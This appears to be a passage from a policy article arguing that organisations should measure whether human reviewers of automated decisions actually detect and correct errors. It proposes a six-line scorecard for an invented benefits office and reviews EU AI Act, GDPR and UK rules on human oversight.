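An organisation that measures only response times has to assume that reviewers detect errors and can correct them. In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS rejects a dozen common assumptions about automated decisions and the people who supervise them. Four of these assumptions directly concern the chain.

| Assumption | Counterexample | Share affected |
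|---|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in an NHS service missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks | Reached in time |
| A person on duty is able to step in | In 2018 the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian | Detected |
| Reviewers want to find errors | Australian officials processed automated debt notices without proper review | Detected |
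| Reviewers have the authority to override | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override software that sorted jobseekers, but some managers discouraged or banned it | Put right |

A measure of staffed hours would have counted the Uber driver as present. Australia's Robodebt scheme resembles what speed targets risk creating. According to the EDPS, staff had the power to override the notices, but their performance targets put the volume of notices ahead of accuracy. The scheme matched income records and did not need AI, but its reviewers had the same job as people who oversee AI.

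Reviewers may also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS describes a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to do this. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one.

Most of these are well-known failures that the EDPS picked to make its point, so they don't show how often the assumptions fail. An organisation has to find that out from its own cases.

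### A scorecard with six lines

The scorecard below is for an invented benefits office where software makes 20,000 decisions a quarter and gets 5% of them wrong. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Line | Example result | Who measures it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and availability, each with a minimum | 96% of cases reviewed within ten working days (minimum 90%); reviewer on duty for 99% of opening hours (minimum 95%) | The operations manager, from the queue software's log | An auditor with the raw timestamps and staff rota |
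| Detection rate | 60% (53% to 67%), from 200 planted errors | A quality team that does not report to the reviewers' manager | An outside expert who tries some of the planted cases and judges how realistic they are |
| False override rate | 3.2% (2% to 5%), from 475 correct decisions | The same quality team, by blind repeat review | An outside expert who judges some of the cases again |
| Net correction, weighted by harm | Harm per 1,000 decisions falls from 500 units to 290 | The quality team, with weights that the office fixed in advance | Anyone, if the office publishes the counts and weights |
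| Time from error to remedy | Half of known errors remedied within 24 days, nine in ten within 70 | The payments department | The appeals body, or a survey of claimants |
| Cases reclassified, withdrawn or timed out | 310, 160 and 30 | The operations manager, from the log, with a reason for each case | An auditor who reopens a random sample |

The speed measure has a minimum, which the office should set according to when delay starts to do serious harm. A team that misses the minimum needs more staff or fewer cases. Teams get no reward for beating it, so they have less reason to skimp on checking.

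With 80% of detected errors corrected, about 46% of all errors are corrected in time (96% × 60% × 80%). Uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of 41% to 51%. The true figure is probably lower, since planted errors tend to be easier to detect than real ones and hard cases are more likely to be late.

Time to remedy starts with the AI's wrong decision and ends when the claimant has the money. A reviewer could override a refusal and close the case on day eight, but the payment might not arrive until day 24. Claimants know when they were paid, so surveying them can expose a false figure, as a survey did with English emergency departments. This measure covers only errors that somebody found, so the office should also report how many there were.

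The last line is a check on the others. The software makes about 1,000 errors a quarter, so the 500 cases that changed category or left the queue without a review could in theory contain up to half of those errors.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main European or UK rules explicitly requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers correct errors.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Proof that errors are corrected |
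|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not explicitly required |
| European technical standards | Voluntary, and meant to be ready before Article 14 applies | Depends on the final standard |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Not required |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Not required |
| UK regulator's guidance | Draft | Not required, though organisations "should" monitor the results of reviews |

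#### The EU AI Act and its standards

Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

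These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days before that date. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms the two-stage delay.

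A regulator could argue that showing a system is "effectively" overseen requires measuring detection, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no detection rate and names no test. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how to provide this oversight or enforce it. The complaint about providing it is fair, but the one about enforcement goes too far, since the Act provides for fines.

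Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules so that the necessary standards would be in place first. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching legal duty. If a stop button and a training record are enough to meet the standard on oversight, few companies will measure detection.

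#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

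A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a person is meaningfully involved in making it. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that this involvement must be more than a token review. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied the article to Uber and fined it €824,990,000. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and had told the drivers too little about it, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed.

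The violation was letting software decide alone, regardless of whether a particular driver had committed fraud. By the same reasoning, a company whose reviewers read every file carefully but missed most of the errors would probably not breach this article.

#### The UK's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, but tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change does not apply to earlier decisions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law enforcement rules, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same test.

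*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions without human involvement. A blind repeat review of a sample also covers only some decisions, so it can be used to measure oversight but not as a substitute for it.

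People who receive an automated decision can ask for a human to review it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must act on the request within one month, or three if the case is complex. UK law sets a deadline for the response but no minimum for how often the reviewer must be right. A claimant whose rent is due in three weeks could be harmed before the organisation has to respond.

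The ICO adds that organisations should monitor the outcomes of these reviews as good practice, though not as a legal requirement, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. In 2019 the regulator also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This check comes closer to testing oversight, though a reviewer can genuinely assess a case and still get it wrong.

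The rules could still change. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *Technology* had given winter 2026 as the date for the final guidance, and on 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming, along with a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will have legal weight in enforcement and draw on a call for evidence about AI agents that closed on 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

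### For and against a common scorecard

Regulators or large customers could ask every organisation to report the same six lines. The first objection is the time this takes. In the invented benefits office, 200 planted errors and 500 repeat reviews take about 82 hours a quarter at seven minutes each. That is 3.5% of the time needed to review 20,000 decisions, not counting the time to prepare the planted cases or settle disputes.

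A small lender with 300 decisions a quarter would have to recheck all of them, which would take as long as the original review. If the AI made 15 errors and the reviewer caught nine, the confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 32% to 84%. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) suggests that small firms already make less use of automated decisions because they lack money and skills, and a heavy reporting duty would not help.

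Identical headings can also make figures look more precisely comparable than they are. Two offices may both report a detection rate of 60%, even though one was tested with easy planted errors and the other with hard ones. Once an official body publishes the figures side by side, offices have a new reason to game them.

The main argument for a common scorecard is that organisations' own descriptions of their oversight reveal little. In a UK government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight at all. Yet when the ICO looked at more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, it found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The findings cover different groups of organisations, so they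 don't contradict each other, but checking outputs can mean anything from a glance to a full review. A scorecard with fixed measures would also make it harder for organisations to report only their most flattering figure, as the US tax service could when it answered either 73% or 21% of calls, depending on the definition.

On balance, it makes sense to standardise the lines and their definitions but not to rank organisations by the results. Small organisations that use the same AI product could share a set of planted errors. The product's supplier should not choose the errors, because it would benefit from an easy test.

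Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more radically that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so requiring a reviewer creates a false sense of security, makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

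On this view, oversight should not count as a safeguard unless someone can show that it works. The benefits office could apply that standard by checking whether the review still reduces harm at the unfavourable end of both intervals, where the detection rate is 53% and the false override rate is 5%. If an uncorrected AI error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the review still removes about 160 of the 500 units of harm per 1,000 decisions, so it meets the standard. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the result could range from 26 more errors to 8 fewer, and the office has not shown that its reviewers help.

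This test doesn't need a precise detection rate, which partly answers the objection about cost. Even the small lender would pass at ten to one, by about 70 units, if its reviewer wrongly overrode nine of the 285 correct decisions and corrected 80% of the errors they caught.

Green's standard would be too strict if it led organisations to remove every reviewer who failed it. A claimant may still deserve a hearing from a person who can change the decision, even if the office can't count on that person to catch errors. A new system has no record to examine, but the office can run a trial with planted errors before any real claimant depends on its reviewers.
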